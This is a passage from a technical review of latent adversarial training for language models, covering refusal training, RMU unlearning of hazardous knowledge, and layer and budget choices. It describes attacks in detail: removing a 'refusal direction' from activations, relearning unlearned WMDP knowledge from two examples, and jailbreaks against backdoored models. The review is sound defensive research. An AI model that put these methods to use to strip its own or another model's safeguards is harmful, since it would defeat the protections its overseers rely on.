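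AdvBench and HEx-PHI are collections of harmful requests, and the AdvBench scores exclude the 100 requests used to build the training data. The improvement was large in Qwen on HEx-PHI and tiny in Llama-3.1 on AdvBench. One likely reason for the tiny improvement in Llama-3.1 is that 90% of its final weights came from the original model.

It is unclear whether the AdvBench and HEx-PHI scores were measured with added noise. Gu and colleagues report elsewhere that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never complies with harmful requests when no noise is added, which is hard to reconcile with a 45.5% success rate on AdvBench without noise. If noise was added, the scores don't show better resistance to ordinary prompts.

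The fragile layers lie between about a third and half of the way through these models, similar to the range that worked best for personality statements. But a layer that is fragile in a finished model isn't necessarily useful to perturb in training. Gu and colleagues don't train at sturdy layers for comparison, so training at any layer might have worked just as well. The measurements are also noisy. The success rate at the most fragile layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranged from 42% to 65% across three random seeds, and the judge model's ratings of the replies matched human labels only 79% of the time.

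Abbas and colleagues looked for the layers that matter to refusal in a different way, by removing a single direction from the activations. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two further-trained versions, one with embedding-space training and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each, they took the mean activation on 100 harmful requests, subtracted the mean on 100 harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting vector $\hat r$ is the refusal direction. They removed it from every activation $x$ using

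$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x.$$

Abbas and colleagues found that the direction most damaging to refusal came from layer 14 of 32 in all three models. LAT at layer 4 therefore didn't change the depth at which refusal was easiest to remove, although it did change how the model represented refusal. They split the differences in activations between paired harmful and harmless requests into perpendicular components. In the LAT model, the two largest components explained about 75% of the variance (54% and 20%). They explained about 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding-space model, almost all of it in the first component.

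This concentration made the direction from the LAT model a stronger weapon. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after the removal of a direction from layer 14:

| Model attacked | Its own direction | Direction from the original | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
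| LAT at layer 4 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When each model had its own direction removed, the LAT model refused least often, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made it more vulnerable to this attack. But its refusal rate was only 3.5 points below the original model's, and the confidence intervals overlap. The embedding-space model's 38.1% overstates its safety, because its own direction made a weak attack. Removing the LAT model's direction instead cut its refusals to 13.7%. When the same direction is removed from all three models, the LAT model refuses most often in both comparisons, although its lead over the embedding-space model is small.

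None of these scores measures jailbreak robustness. The attacker edits activations at every layer, a kind of access LAT isn't meant to defend against. Abbas and colleagues also didn't train a model with LAT at layer 14, where refusal is easiest to remove, to compare with the model trained at layer 4.

The LAT model also gave unusually many invalid responses after removal of a direction computed at layer 2, 3 or 4, which didn't happen in the other two models. Abbas and colleagues suggest that perturbing layer 4 might explain the problem there, but they don't explain it at layers 2 and 3. The weight updates may have changed those layers too, since the gradient flows back past the perturbation. Repeating the test on models with LAT at layers 8 and 16 would show whether the affected layers depend on which layer is perturbed.

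## Unlearning and the distance to the layer being trained

In refusal training and backdoor removal, the defence loss depends on the model's output, so every layer after the perturbation can learn to counteract it. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) computes its loss from the activations at one intermediate layer. A perturbation that enters after that layer can't affect the loss, and one that enters just before it leaves few layers to respond. In a layer sweep for RMU, the perturbation's distance from the layer where the loss is computed therefore matters as well as its depth in the model.

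### Three layer choices

Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge. Training uses a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set of ordinary text. RMU pushes the activations at a matching layer $\ell$ toward a fixed random vector on the forget set and keeps them close to their original values on the retain set.

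The later layers then receive nearly meaningless input whenever the text is hazardous. The informal research note *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes this as flooding the residual stream with "junk", and reports that a simple intervention to clear the junk mostly restores the model's coherence.

Sheshadri and colleagues added latent perturbations to this method (RMU-LAT), which left them with three layers or sets of layers to choose:

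- **The matching layer**, $\ell$, where the loss compares activations with the random vector.
- **The trained layers.** RMU updates only the MLP weights in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$.
- **The perturbed layer**, where the adversary adds $\delta$.

They kept the original RMU settings for the matching and trained layers, to limit the number of combinations, and varied only the perturbed layer.

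### Where the perturbation enters the loss

The RMU-LAT loss, as printed, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x_{\text{forget}}}\|M(t)+\delta-c\,u\|_2^2+\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{t\in x_{\text{retain}}}\|M(t)-M_0(t)\|_2^2.$$

Here $M(t)$ is the current model's activation for token $t$ at the matching layer, $M_0(t)$ is the original model's, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The random unit vector $u$ stays fixed during training. Sheshadri and colleagues set $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$, as in the original recipe for Zephyr-7B.

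The adversary has a different loss from the weights. It is optimized to find the $\delta$ that makes the forget-set text easiest to predict, so its gradient comes from the model's output, while the gradient for the weights comes from layer $\ell$.

The printed formula adds $\delta$ to the matched activation, but the paper's text places it on the activations immediately before the matching layer, which is a different training problem. In the printed version, $\delta$ is a constant during the weight update, so it only moves the target from $c\,u$ to $c\,u-\delta$. The weights learn to push activations somewhat further from the direction that helped the adversary, but they don't learn to resist a perturbation, because no trained layer processes a perturbed state.

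In the version that the text describes, layer $\ell$ processes the perturbed activation $h_{\ell-1}+\delta$. For a small perturbation, its output is about

$$F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}+\delta)\approx F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})+\delta+B\delta,$$

where $F_\ell$ is the whole layer and $B$ describes how its attention and MLP blocks respond to small changes. The lone $\delta$ is the part that the residual stream carries through unchanged. To reach the random vector with or without the perturbation, the layer has to learn to make $B\delta$ cancel $\delta$.

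The formula may be shorthand for running the model with the perturbation in place. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their code, which would show which version they ran. The rest of this section follows the text.

### One layer before, or two

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing the layer just before the matching layer helped most. Perturbing layer $\ell-2$ required a smaller bound, because otherwise the adversary prevented RMU from unlearning. They describe this comparison only in words and publish no curve or scores by layer.

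| Perturbation added after | Trained layers that process it before matching | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Layer $\ell-2$ | $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ | Needed a smaller bound |
| Layer $\ell-1$ | $\ell$ | Greatest benefit |
| Layer $\ell$, before matching | None | The case in the printed formula |
| Any later layer | None | Can't affect the matching loss |

The adversary is harder to handle at $\ell-2$, even though two trained layers can respond to it there instead of one. A plausible explanation is that the perturbation also grows more as it passes through two layers, though this is an inference that was not tested in the paper. Each layer contains an attention block that can spread the disturbance to later tokens, and RMU doesn't train attention weights. By the time the activations reach layer $\ell$, the disturbance may be too large for the trained MLPs to cancel. The loss would then stay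 high however the MLP weights changed, and the activations would never settle near the random vector. A smaller bound on the perturbation would keep the disturbance small enough for the MLPs to correct.

Norm growth probably matters less here, because the norms of adjacent layers usually differ by little.

To test this explanation, one could measure how far each perturbation moves the activations at layer $\ell$, then adjust the bounds until both placements move them equally far. If perturbing at $\ell-1$ still gave better results, the size of the movement couldn't be the whole reason.

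The comparison also can't separate distance from depth, because the matching layer $\ell$ was never changed. If $\ell$ were 7, the result could mean "perturb one layer before the matching layer" or "perturb layer 6". Repeating the comparison with $\ell = 12$ would distinguish the two, but it would need a new plain RMU baseline, since moving $\ell$ may change how well RMU works without an adversary.

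The choice of which layers to train can by itself have a large effect on unlearning. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) varied which layers of Llama-3.2-1B an unlearning method updates, while keeping the objective fixed. On a measure of remaining knowledge, where lower is better, the original model scored 5.80. Updating one late layer lowered the score to 2.35, while updating layers 1 to 4 lowered it only to 4.80 and reduced utility far more. This result is a good reason to train the same layers in every run of a sweep, although the method isn't RMU and the experiment doesn't sweep a perturbation.

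The same question of distance applies to other methods with a loss inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes one such method, PRISM. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden activations, to tell harmful representations from safe ones under adversarial perturbations. Unlearning then pushes the harmful representations into the region that the probe classifies as safe.

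### Hazardous knowledge and relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU-LAT on Zephyr-7B-beta, using biology and cybersecurity documents as forget sets. They also tried LAT with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Gradient ascent has no matching layer, so its losses depend on the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_j\log P(t_j\mid f(t_{<j})+\delta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=-\sum_j\log\big(1-P(t_j\mid f(t_{<j})+\delta)\big).$$

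The adversary raises the probability of each token $t_j$ given the tokens before it, and the weight update lowers that probability. Training also includes the usual benign loss. The gradient-ascent runs trained rank-64 LoRA adapters, while the RMU runs trained all the MLP weights in three layers, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of having a matching layer.

Random guessing scores 25% on the WMDP questions. Gradient ascent cut the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT cut it further to 26.9%. RMU cut the cybersecurity score from 43.2% to 28.4%, and adding LAT cut it to 24.4%, which is at chance. RMU-LAT scored 1.2 percentage points lower than RMU alone on MMLU and 2.1 points lower on AGIEval, another test of general ability.

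They then tried to bring the knowledge back with an attack that trains on the same two examples from the forget set for 20 iterations. They recorded the highest WMDP score after 5, 10 or 20 iterations. The table gives means and standard errors over three seeds.

| | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 ± 1.5% | 42.2 ± 0.9% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 ± 3.8% | 40.0 ± 1.1% |
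| RMU | 50.3 ± 5.8% | 35.0 ± 1.2% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 ± 7.4% | 31.0 ± 2.0% |

Relearning on just two examples undid most of the unlearning. Without LAT, it closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 59.9% with LAT. If RMU mostly adds junk and leaves the knowledge in place, retraining only has to stop the model from producing the junk, which would explain the fast recovery.

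LAT looks more resistant to relearning when recovery is measured as a share of the lost score than when it is measured in points. In cybersecurity, relearning raised the scores of both the RMU and RMU-LAT models by 6.6 points. The RMU-LAT model recovered a smaller share only because it started further below the original model. In biology, the model trained with gradient ascent gained 25.6 points, and the one trained with gradient ascent and LAT gained 28.5. LAT didn't slow the recovery in either case, but it left the model with less knowledge after the attack because it had removed more beforehand.

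All four comparisons in the table favour LAT, but none of the differences reaches two standard errors. A sweep that used relearning to rank layers would need more than three seeds, especially for biology, where the scores vary most.

LLM GAT is a public collection of 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, covering eight methods, including RMU with LAT. Other researchers could use it to compare methods under stronger relearning attacks without training their own unlearned models.

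### Harry Potter

The Harry Potter experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and the Who's Harry Potter method, which trains the model on a version of the books in which generic terms replace the distinctive ones. Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss that penalizes predicting the original text, and compared the modified method with and without LAT.

GPT-4 judged how much knowledge of the series the model's continuations revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575, the version without LAT 0.116 and the version with LAT 0.039. Under a jailbreak prompt, LAT lowered the score from 0.066 to 0.034, and in Spanish from 0.038 to 0.012. When the prompt included an excerpt from the books, the scores were almost equal, at 0.032 and 0.028. LAT also lowered the MMLU score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

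Another experiment shaped the bound to let the adversary make larger changes in directions where activations naturally vary more. Unlearning was weaker, but general ability fell less. The experiment also introduced low-rank adapters, so the bound may not explain these differences.

### A sweep from the embeddings to layer 30

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, published a sweep for a method without a matching layer. Their method, latent adversarial unlearning, perturbs the residual stream at one layer to bring back forgotten facts, then trains the model against the perturbation. They combined it with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimization (NPO), whose loss is

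$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $P_0$ is the original model's probability for the text to forget, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model makes $y$ less probable than it originally was.

The main results use perturbations at layer 4 and six inner optimization steps. The forget set contains questions about a well-known person, such as Stephen King, and the neighbour set contains questions about related facts that the model should keep. The scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are ROUGE-L overlap with the correct answers, averaged over ten people.

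| | Forget set (lower is better) | Neighbour set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent, perturbed | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO, perturbed | 15.5 | 63.3 |

Perturbation helped NPO much more than it helped gradient ascent. The NPO formula suggests a reason that Yuan and colleagues don't give. If $r=P/P_0$, NPO pushes $\log P$ down with strength $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which fades as the model forgets. With $\beta=1$, the push is 0.02 at $r=0.01$. If a perturbation brings $r$ back up to 0.5, the push rises to 0.67, so training continues on facts for which plain NPO's push would be close to zero.

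The neighbour scores also fell, so some of the gain might come from stronger unlearning in general. Longer training with plain NPO might have produced a similar trade-off.

Yuan and colleagues then varied the perturbed layer from 0 (the embeddings) to 30 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Shallow layers worked best, the embeddings didn't work at all, and results from deeper layers approached those of the method without perturbation. They report one unlearned model and plot the scores without listing them, so readers can't reliably distinguish layer 4 from its neighbours.

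They attribute the weak effect of deep perturbations to their limited influence on the output. That fits the NPO formula, because a perturbation that barely changes $P$ also barely changes the loss. But they describe the $L_2$ bound as a constant, so growth in activation norms across layers could produce the same curve even if depth made no difference.

Their explanation for the embeddings is less convincing. They argue that the perturbation should approximate an adversarial suffix, but that perturbing the embeddings changes the whole prompt. But in a decoder-only model, a suffix can't change the activations of earlier tokens at any layer, so perturbing those tokens at layer 4 is just as unlike adding a suffix. Another possible explanation is that a perturbation bound that suits layer 4 is too large for the embedding vectors, which are smaller.

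A separate experiment varied the number of inner steps. With zero steps, the perturbation was only a small random vector, but the model still forgot more than it did without perturbation. Adding steps improved results at first and then made them worse. Some of the benefit at a shallow layer may therefore come from noise, and a sweep with zero steps at every layer would show how much.

Optimized-suffix attacks raised the scores of NPO models trained without perturbations nearly twice as much as those of models trained with perturbations. The survey *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) concludes that latent adversarial methods make unlearning significantly more robust but increase running time and can't fully prevent leakage under stronger attacks.

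### A different best layer in Llama-2

In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied which layer of Llama-2-7B-chat they perturbed and found that layer 10 worked best. The task was to forget biographies of fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. Like Yuan and colleagues, they plot the comparison but don't list scores by layer.

The adversary raises the unlearning loss in four steps under an $L_\infty$ bound. It stays off for the first epoch, then acts only when the gradient norm is below 60% of its value at the end of that epoch. This avoids attacking a model whose weights are still changing rapidly. Another part of the loss penalizes conflict between the weight updates for forgetting and those for retaining.

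Li and colleagues call layer 10 the "semantic entry", where they think the model moves from syntax to meaning. They argue that perturbations at layers 0 to 2 affect only words, and that layers 20 to 30 are too close to the output for backpropagation to update the weights effectively. Their argument about the later layers is incomplete, because the gradient still reaches the weights before the perturbation, but few layers remain after it to learn a correction.

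The perturbations also resembled representations of names in the forget set, with cosine similarities above 0.6, and were nearly perpendicular to those of names in the retain set. This suggests that the adversary found relevant content, but it would support layer 10 in particular only if the match were weaker at other layers.

On TOFU, the method left less text memorized than LAT or RMU and preserved more general ability. Its average score on four measures of memorization was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for LAT and 0.14 for RMU. Its utility score stayed at 0.59 after unlearning, while LAT scored 0.41 and RMU 0.45.

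Removing the adversary raised the memory score to 0.94, slightly above the original model's 0.91. This is strange because a baseline with no adversary and nearly the same forgetting and retaining losses scored 0.20. Without the adversary, the penalty on conflicting updates may have blocked forgetting. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much a perturbation at layer 10 would add to an ordinary unlearning method.

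Layer 10 has a relative depth of 0.31, compared with 0.125 for the layer 4 that Yuan and colleagues used. In both sweeps, perturbing the embeddings or late layers worked poorly, but the sweeps used different models, losses and bounds, any of which could explain the difference between layers 4 and 10. Li and colleagues also perturbed layer 4 in a smaller Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, but they reported no sweep to support that choice.

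## Perturbing several layers at once

All the sweeps so far perturb one layer per run. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed several layers at once in their jailbreak and backdoor experiments. They write that perturbing the residual stream at several layers, with a separate bound at each, "typically yielded better results" than perturbing one. After experimenting with different choices, they settled on four evenly spaced layers.

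Sheshadri and colleagues' 2024 paper has no table supporting this claim. The guide to their released code lists notebooks for latent attacks, jailbreaks, backdoors and two unlearning tasks, but none for comparing numbers of layers. The abstract of the 2025 journal version doesn't mention the number of layers either. The claim is best read as something the researchers noticed while tuning. It has some value because they tuned the method on several tasks, but a reader can't tell how large the improvement was or whether it was in robustness, general performance or both.

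It is also unclear which single layers multi-layer perturbation was compared against. Suppose training at four different layers gives attack success rates of 2%, 6%, 9% and 15%, and perturbing all four together gives 4%. Perturbing all four is then better than perturbing a typical single layer but worse than perturbing the best one, so it makes sense only for a developer who can't run a sweep to find the best layer.

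"Typically" also allows for exceptions. With RMU, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues tried several combinations and got the best results from a single layer.

### Joint optimization

In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary optimizes the perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, along with one at the embeddings. Leaving the embeddings aside, write $F_{8\to16}$ for the computation in layers 9 to 16. The perturbed states are then

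$$\tilde h_8 = h_8+\delta_8,\qquad \tilde h_{16}=F_{8\to16}(\tilde h_8)+\delta_{16},$$

and so on for layers 24 and 30. The adversary solves one problem with four constraints:

$$\min_{\|\delta_l\|_2\le\epsilon_l}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta_8,\delta_{16},\delta_{24},\delta_{30}).$$

Each PGD iteration runs the model forward with all four perturbations in place. One backward pass gives a gradient for each perturbation, and the projection acts on each perturbation separately.

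The paper's main text makes clear that each layer's perturbation has its own bound. The formulas in the appendix contain only one $\delta$ and one $\epsilon$, so someone reimplementing the method could think a single bound applies to all the perturbations combined. With four layers and equal values of $\epsilon$, separate bounds allow a joint norm of $2\epsilon$, twice what a shared bound would allow.

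An early perturbation changes the state that the later ones act on. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021), which studies image classifiers, calls the disturbance that reaches a layer from earlier perturbations the accumulated perturbation. For small changes in a transformer, the total disturbance at layer 16 is about

$$\delta_8 + B\,\delta_8+\delta_{16}.$$

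Here $B\,\delta_8$ is the response of the blocks in layers 9 to 16. Even if those blocks didn't respond at all, four perturbations of norm $\epsilon$ in the same direction would add up to $4\epsilon$ by layer 30. So limiting the perturbation at each layer to $\epsilon$ doesn't keep the state at layer 30 within $\epsilon$ of its clean value.

The later perturbations can also depend on the earlier ones. For example, the change at layer 8 might make the model worse at detecting that a request is harmful, while the change at layer 24 pushes it toward complying. Each change might fail without the other, so an adversary that fitted each perturbation separately on clean activations could miss the combination.

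In a run that perturbs four layers, the perturbation at layer 8 may already make the harmful reply almost certain. The attack loss is then nearly flat, so the later perturbations get very small gradients and may contribute little. As a result, the run has roughly the same effect as one that perturbs only layer 8. To check for this, one could remove each perturbation in turn after the inner loop and record how much the attack loss rises.

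Perturbing several layers might train a better defence even if it doesn't make a stronger attack. A model perturbed only at layer 8 could learn to cancel the perturbation by layer 12, so its later layers would rarely have to handle a perturbed state. With another perturbation at layer 24, cancelling the first would no longer be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it would be hard to distinguish from the simpler one that the adversary was allowed more total perturbation.

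### Matching the budget

Perturbing four layers with a full bound at each allows the adversary more total perturbation than perturbing one. The two settings therefore differ in both the number of layers perturbed and the total perturbation allowed.

A linear example shows how much this matters. Suppose one unit of perturbation at four different layers shifts the output toward the bad answer by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that the effects add up. If the adversary uses sizes $s_1,\dots,s_4$, the total shift is

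$$4s_1+3s_2+2s_3+s_4.$$

The result depends on which budget the experimenter holds equal:

| Budget rule | Size at each layer | Output shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Full unit at every layer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| Joint $L_2$ norm of 1, split evenly | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 5 |
| Joint $L_2$ norm of 1, best split | 0.73, 0.55, 0.37, 0.18 | 5.5 |
| Summed norm of 1, split evenly | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2.5 |
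| Summed norm of 1, best split | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The joint $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes, so four perturbations of size 0.5 have a joint norm of 1. The summed norm adds the sizes.

With a full unit at every layer, the four-layer attack is two and a half times as strong as the best single-layer attack. With equal summed norms, it is weaker, and an adversary free to choose the split would perturb only one layer. Constraining the joint $L_2$ norm falls between these two cases. Under that constraint, an even split over four layers beats the best single layer only if the four effects add up to more than twice the largest. Effects of 4, 1, 1 and 1 would fail this condition, since half a unit at each layer gives 3.5, which is less than the 4 from a full unit at the best layer.

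None of these rules is the correct one. The joint $L_2$ norm treats the four perturbations as one long vector, which is natural mathematically, but nothing about a transformer makes a unit at layer 8 equivalent to a unit at layer 30. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) ran into this problem with image classifiers, and found that the bounds had to be balanced across layers. It settled on

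$$\epsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\text{in}}}\,\epsilon,$$

where $d_l$ is the number of coordinates at layer $l$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number in the input. The residual stream of a transformer has the same width at every layer, so for a fixed prompt length this rule would leave only the factor $1/l$ to distinguish one hidden layer from another, and the bounds would shrink with depth. A relative bound does the reverse, because activation norms usually grow with depth. Someone who copied the image rule into a language model would therefore get a very different attack from someone who used a relative bound.

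Runs with the same settings may also produce perturbations of different sizes. In *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which trains language models to handle rephrased prompts, a smaller $\epsilon$ means a tighter constraint on the inner loop, but the perturbation's norm grew steadily through the loop whatever the value of $\epsilon$. That paper's constraint works differently from the projection in PGD, so the norm may not grow this way in Sheshadri and colleagues' method. Still, a comparison between one layer and four should report the norms that the perturbations reached.

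Sheshadri and colleagues write that they ran hyperparameter sweeps to select a perturbation bound in all their experiments, but they don't say whether this includes their early single-layer runs. If it does, the budget problem undermines the original claim much less. In the linear example, a single layer with a bound of 2.5 also shifts the output by 10, and a sweep over bounds would find that setting if it helped. But if they tuned the bound for four layers and reused it for one, the single-layer adversary was simply weaker.

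A stronger attack also doesn't necessarily train a better defence. In the RMU experiments, an adversary with too large a bound at the wrong layer stopped the model from unlearning at all. A shift of 10 could be too large for training to correct, or training might correct it only by making the model refuse nearly everything. The linear example describes only the attack, so the quality of the resulting model has to be measured.

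### How the four-layer heuristic spread

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed two sets of four hidden layers, one for backdoors and one for jailbreaks, with no layer in common. The backdoor set is evenly spaced, at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The jailbreak set would be evenly spaced too if it ended at layer 32 instead of 30, but 32 is the last layer, and perturbing the prompt after it would barely affect the reply.

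Later papers adapted these sets to models of other depths:

| Paper and model | Layers in model | Perturbed places | Relative depth of the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B | 32 | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.94 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors, Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | 0.13, 0.38, 0.63, 0.88 |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Qwen3-8B | 36 | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.67, 0.83 |
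| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Gemma-2-2B | 26 | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24 | 0.31, 0.62, 0.92 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24 | 0.19, 0.38, 0.57 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 8, 19, 29, 38 | 0.19, 0.45, 0.69, 0.90 |

The sparse-autoencoder paper, from February 2026, uses LAT as a baseline for its own jailbreak defence, which steers activations while the model runs. It gives one set of layer numbers for all four of its models. The deepest perturbation is two layers from the end of Gemma-2-2B but 18 layers from the end of Gemma-2-9B, so the set does not span the larger network.

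The paper reports no other layer sets for LAT. Its own steering method used a layer chosen on validation data from the middle layer of each model and the layers on either side, except in Qwen, where only one layer was available. LAT still reached higher peak safety than the steering method on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced usefulness much more. LAT might have done better on that model if its layers had also been tuned, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

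*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, from September 2026, scales the layer numbers to each model's depth. Besides the Gemma set in the table, it perturbs layers 7, 16, 25 and 32 of the 36 in Ministral-8B, and layers 6, 14, 22 and 29 of the 32 in OLMo-2-7B. This stays closer to the idea of even spacing. The paper mentions an extensive grid search over hyperparameters but doesn't list the layers among the settings searched, and it uses one LAT configuration for all three applications.

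The two papers perturb different layers of Gemma-2-9B, and neither reports comparing its choice of layers with an alternative. Their good results show that training with several perturbed layers can work, but not that four layers are better than one or that either set is better than the other.

Abbas and colleagues still perturbed only layer 4, which they describe as the optimal configuration identified by Casper and colleagues. *Same Question, Different Words* also perturbs one layer and leaves perturbing several to future work. It cites Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues as precedents for using one layer, but Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed several layers in their main experiments.

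The informal claim has started to look firmer when cited. The abstract of Altinisik's 2025 paper says recent work has shown that decoder models "achieve improved robustness by applying AT across multiple layers", where AT is adversarial training. That is accurate if it means that models trained this way became more robust than models trained without AT. But a reader could easily conclude that a published study had compared perturbing several layers with perturbing one.

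### Ablations on the number of layers

The closest published test is in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. On Qwen3-8B, perturbing five places at once reached a given attack success rate in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer. The method therefore kept all five places, even though layers 8 to 16 had the largest effect when perturbed alone.

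Unlike the original claim, this result compares perturbing the five places with perturbing the best single layer, as well as a typical one. But it compares only speed, and is described in one sentence without numbers. Perturbing one layer for longer might have reached the same attack success rate, or a lower one.

Fewer steps also don't always mean less compute, because each PGD iteration runs all 36 layers when the embeddings are perturbed, but only 24 when layer 12 alone is perturbed. If each forward, backward or weight-gradient computation counts as one unit per layer, a training step with eight PGD iterations and two full passes takes 792 units for the five-place version and 600 for layer 12. The five-place version would have to finish in about 24% fewer steps to use the same total compute.

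The larger budget could also explain the speed, since the paper mentions no reduction in the radius of 6 when the adversary perturbs five places instead of one. The plateau it reports at larger radii doesn't rule this out, because a plateau for the five-place version may not hold for a single layer.

The comparison also leaves out perturbing layers 8, 12 and 16 together. Since the middle layers did best alone, this set might beat both the best single layer and the evenly spaced set. Without such a run, we can't tell whether the number of layers or their spread made the difference.

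*Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) has a cleaner ablation, but it perturbs hidden states during reinforcement learning, to correct for differences between the model being trained and the one that generated the data. The paper compares perturbing all 28 layers, a band of five layers (near the start, in the middle or toward the end), and only the output scores. Perturbing all the layers gave the highest average accuracy on single-turn tasks and the best overall score on multi-turn ones. Perturbing only the output scores worked worst.

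This supports the idea that perturbing many layers can work better than perturbing a few. The result transfers poorly to LAT because the scores measure accuracy on tasks, not resistance to attacks. Going from five layers to 28 also increases the total perturbation unless the perturbation at each layer is reduced to compensate. The narrowest hidden-layer condition already perturbs five layers, so the experiment doesn't test one layer against four.

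In image classification, *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* tested perturbing all layers, all convolutional layers and all normalization layers. A smaller set worked best: the input, the first convolution and the outputs of the residual blocks. The best number of layers may therefore be somewhere between one and all of them, and there is no reason to prefer four until someone tests other numbers.

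### An experiment that would test the claim

A matched test could use Llama-3-8B-instruct and Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training, with the same data, trainable weights and number of updates in every run. The embeddings would stay unperturbed throughout. Seven configurations would be enough to separate the main explanations:

| Configuration | Perturbed layers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
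| Four single-layer runs | 8, 16, 24 or 30 | The best single layer, as well as the average |
| Spread set | 8, 16, 24 and 30 together | The heuristic itself |
| Adjacent set | Four neighbouring layers around the best single one | Several layers without the even spacing |
| Random layer | One of 8, 16, 24 and 30, drawn again for each batch | Exposure to all four depths without a joint attack |

The random-layer configuration has a precedent in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, which considers random layer selection for image classifiers. If the random-layer configuration did as well as the spread set, the benefit would come from training at several depths, and the perturbations wouldn't need to be applied at the same time.

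The experiment should answer a practical question and an explanatory one, which need different perturbation budgets. For a developer, the practical question is which configuration gives the best model. To answer it, each configuration should get its own sweep over radii and be compared at its best radius. The larger total norm from perturbing four layers doesn't matter here, because compute is the only resource that perturbation uses during training.

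Finding out why perturbing several layers helps requires attacks of equal strength. No norm is clearly the right one to match, so the experimenter could instead choose the radius for each configuration at which the inner loop reaches the same average attack loss on the original model. The attacks would then start out equally strong, and the experimenter could log the loss during training to check whether they stay that way.

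With four radii and three seeds, the practical comparison takes 84 training runs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that each of their training runs took less than 12 hours, and that all except those involving R2D2 used a single A100 or H100 GPU. The 84 runs should therefore need at most about 1,000 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the scoring attacks. These attacks would have to be stronger than the original six, which rarely succeeded against the multi-layer Llama-3 model.

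The single-layer runs would include 16 combinations of layer and radius and the spread set only four, so the final scores should come from new prompts and attacks. If the spread set still scored better with each configuration at its best radius, developers would have a good reason to use it. If its advantage disappeared once the attacks were equally strong, the extra layers would mainly be a convenient way to strengthen the adversary.

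## Explanations for why the best layer changes

Latent adversarial training worked best at layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa and most reliably at layers 9 to 12 of 32 in Zeng and colleagues' backdoored models. Altinisik and colleagues had success at the last layer of BERT. Differences in perturbation strength could explain some of this variation. Researchers have also given reasons why depth itself should matter, and these lead to different predictions about which layer to perturb.

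### Abstraction

Casper and colleagues motivated LAT with the idea that a model gradually builds compressed, abstract representations of the concepts it uses. An adversary that perturbs the embeddings can make a harmful request look harmless only by changing the vectors of individual tokens. Once the model has computed something like "this request is harmful", a small change to that representation may be enough to make the request look harmless.

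If this is right, perturbing a hidden layer should work better than perturbing the embeddings, and the best layer should be at or soon after the layer where the relevant concept forms. The best layer should also differ between behaviours, since a model can detect a trigger word at an earlier layer than the meaning of a paragraph.

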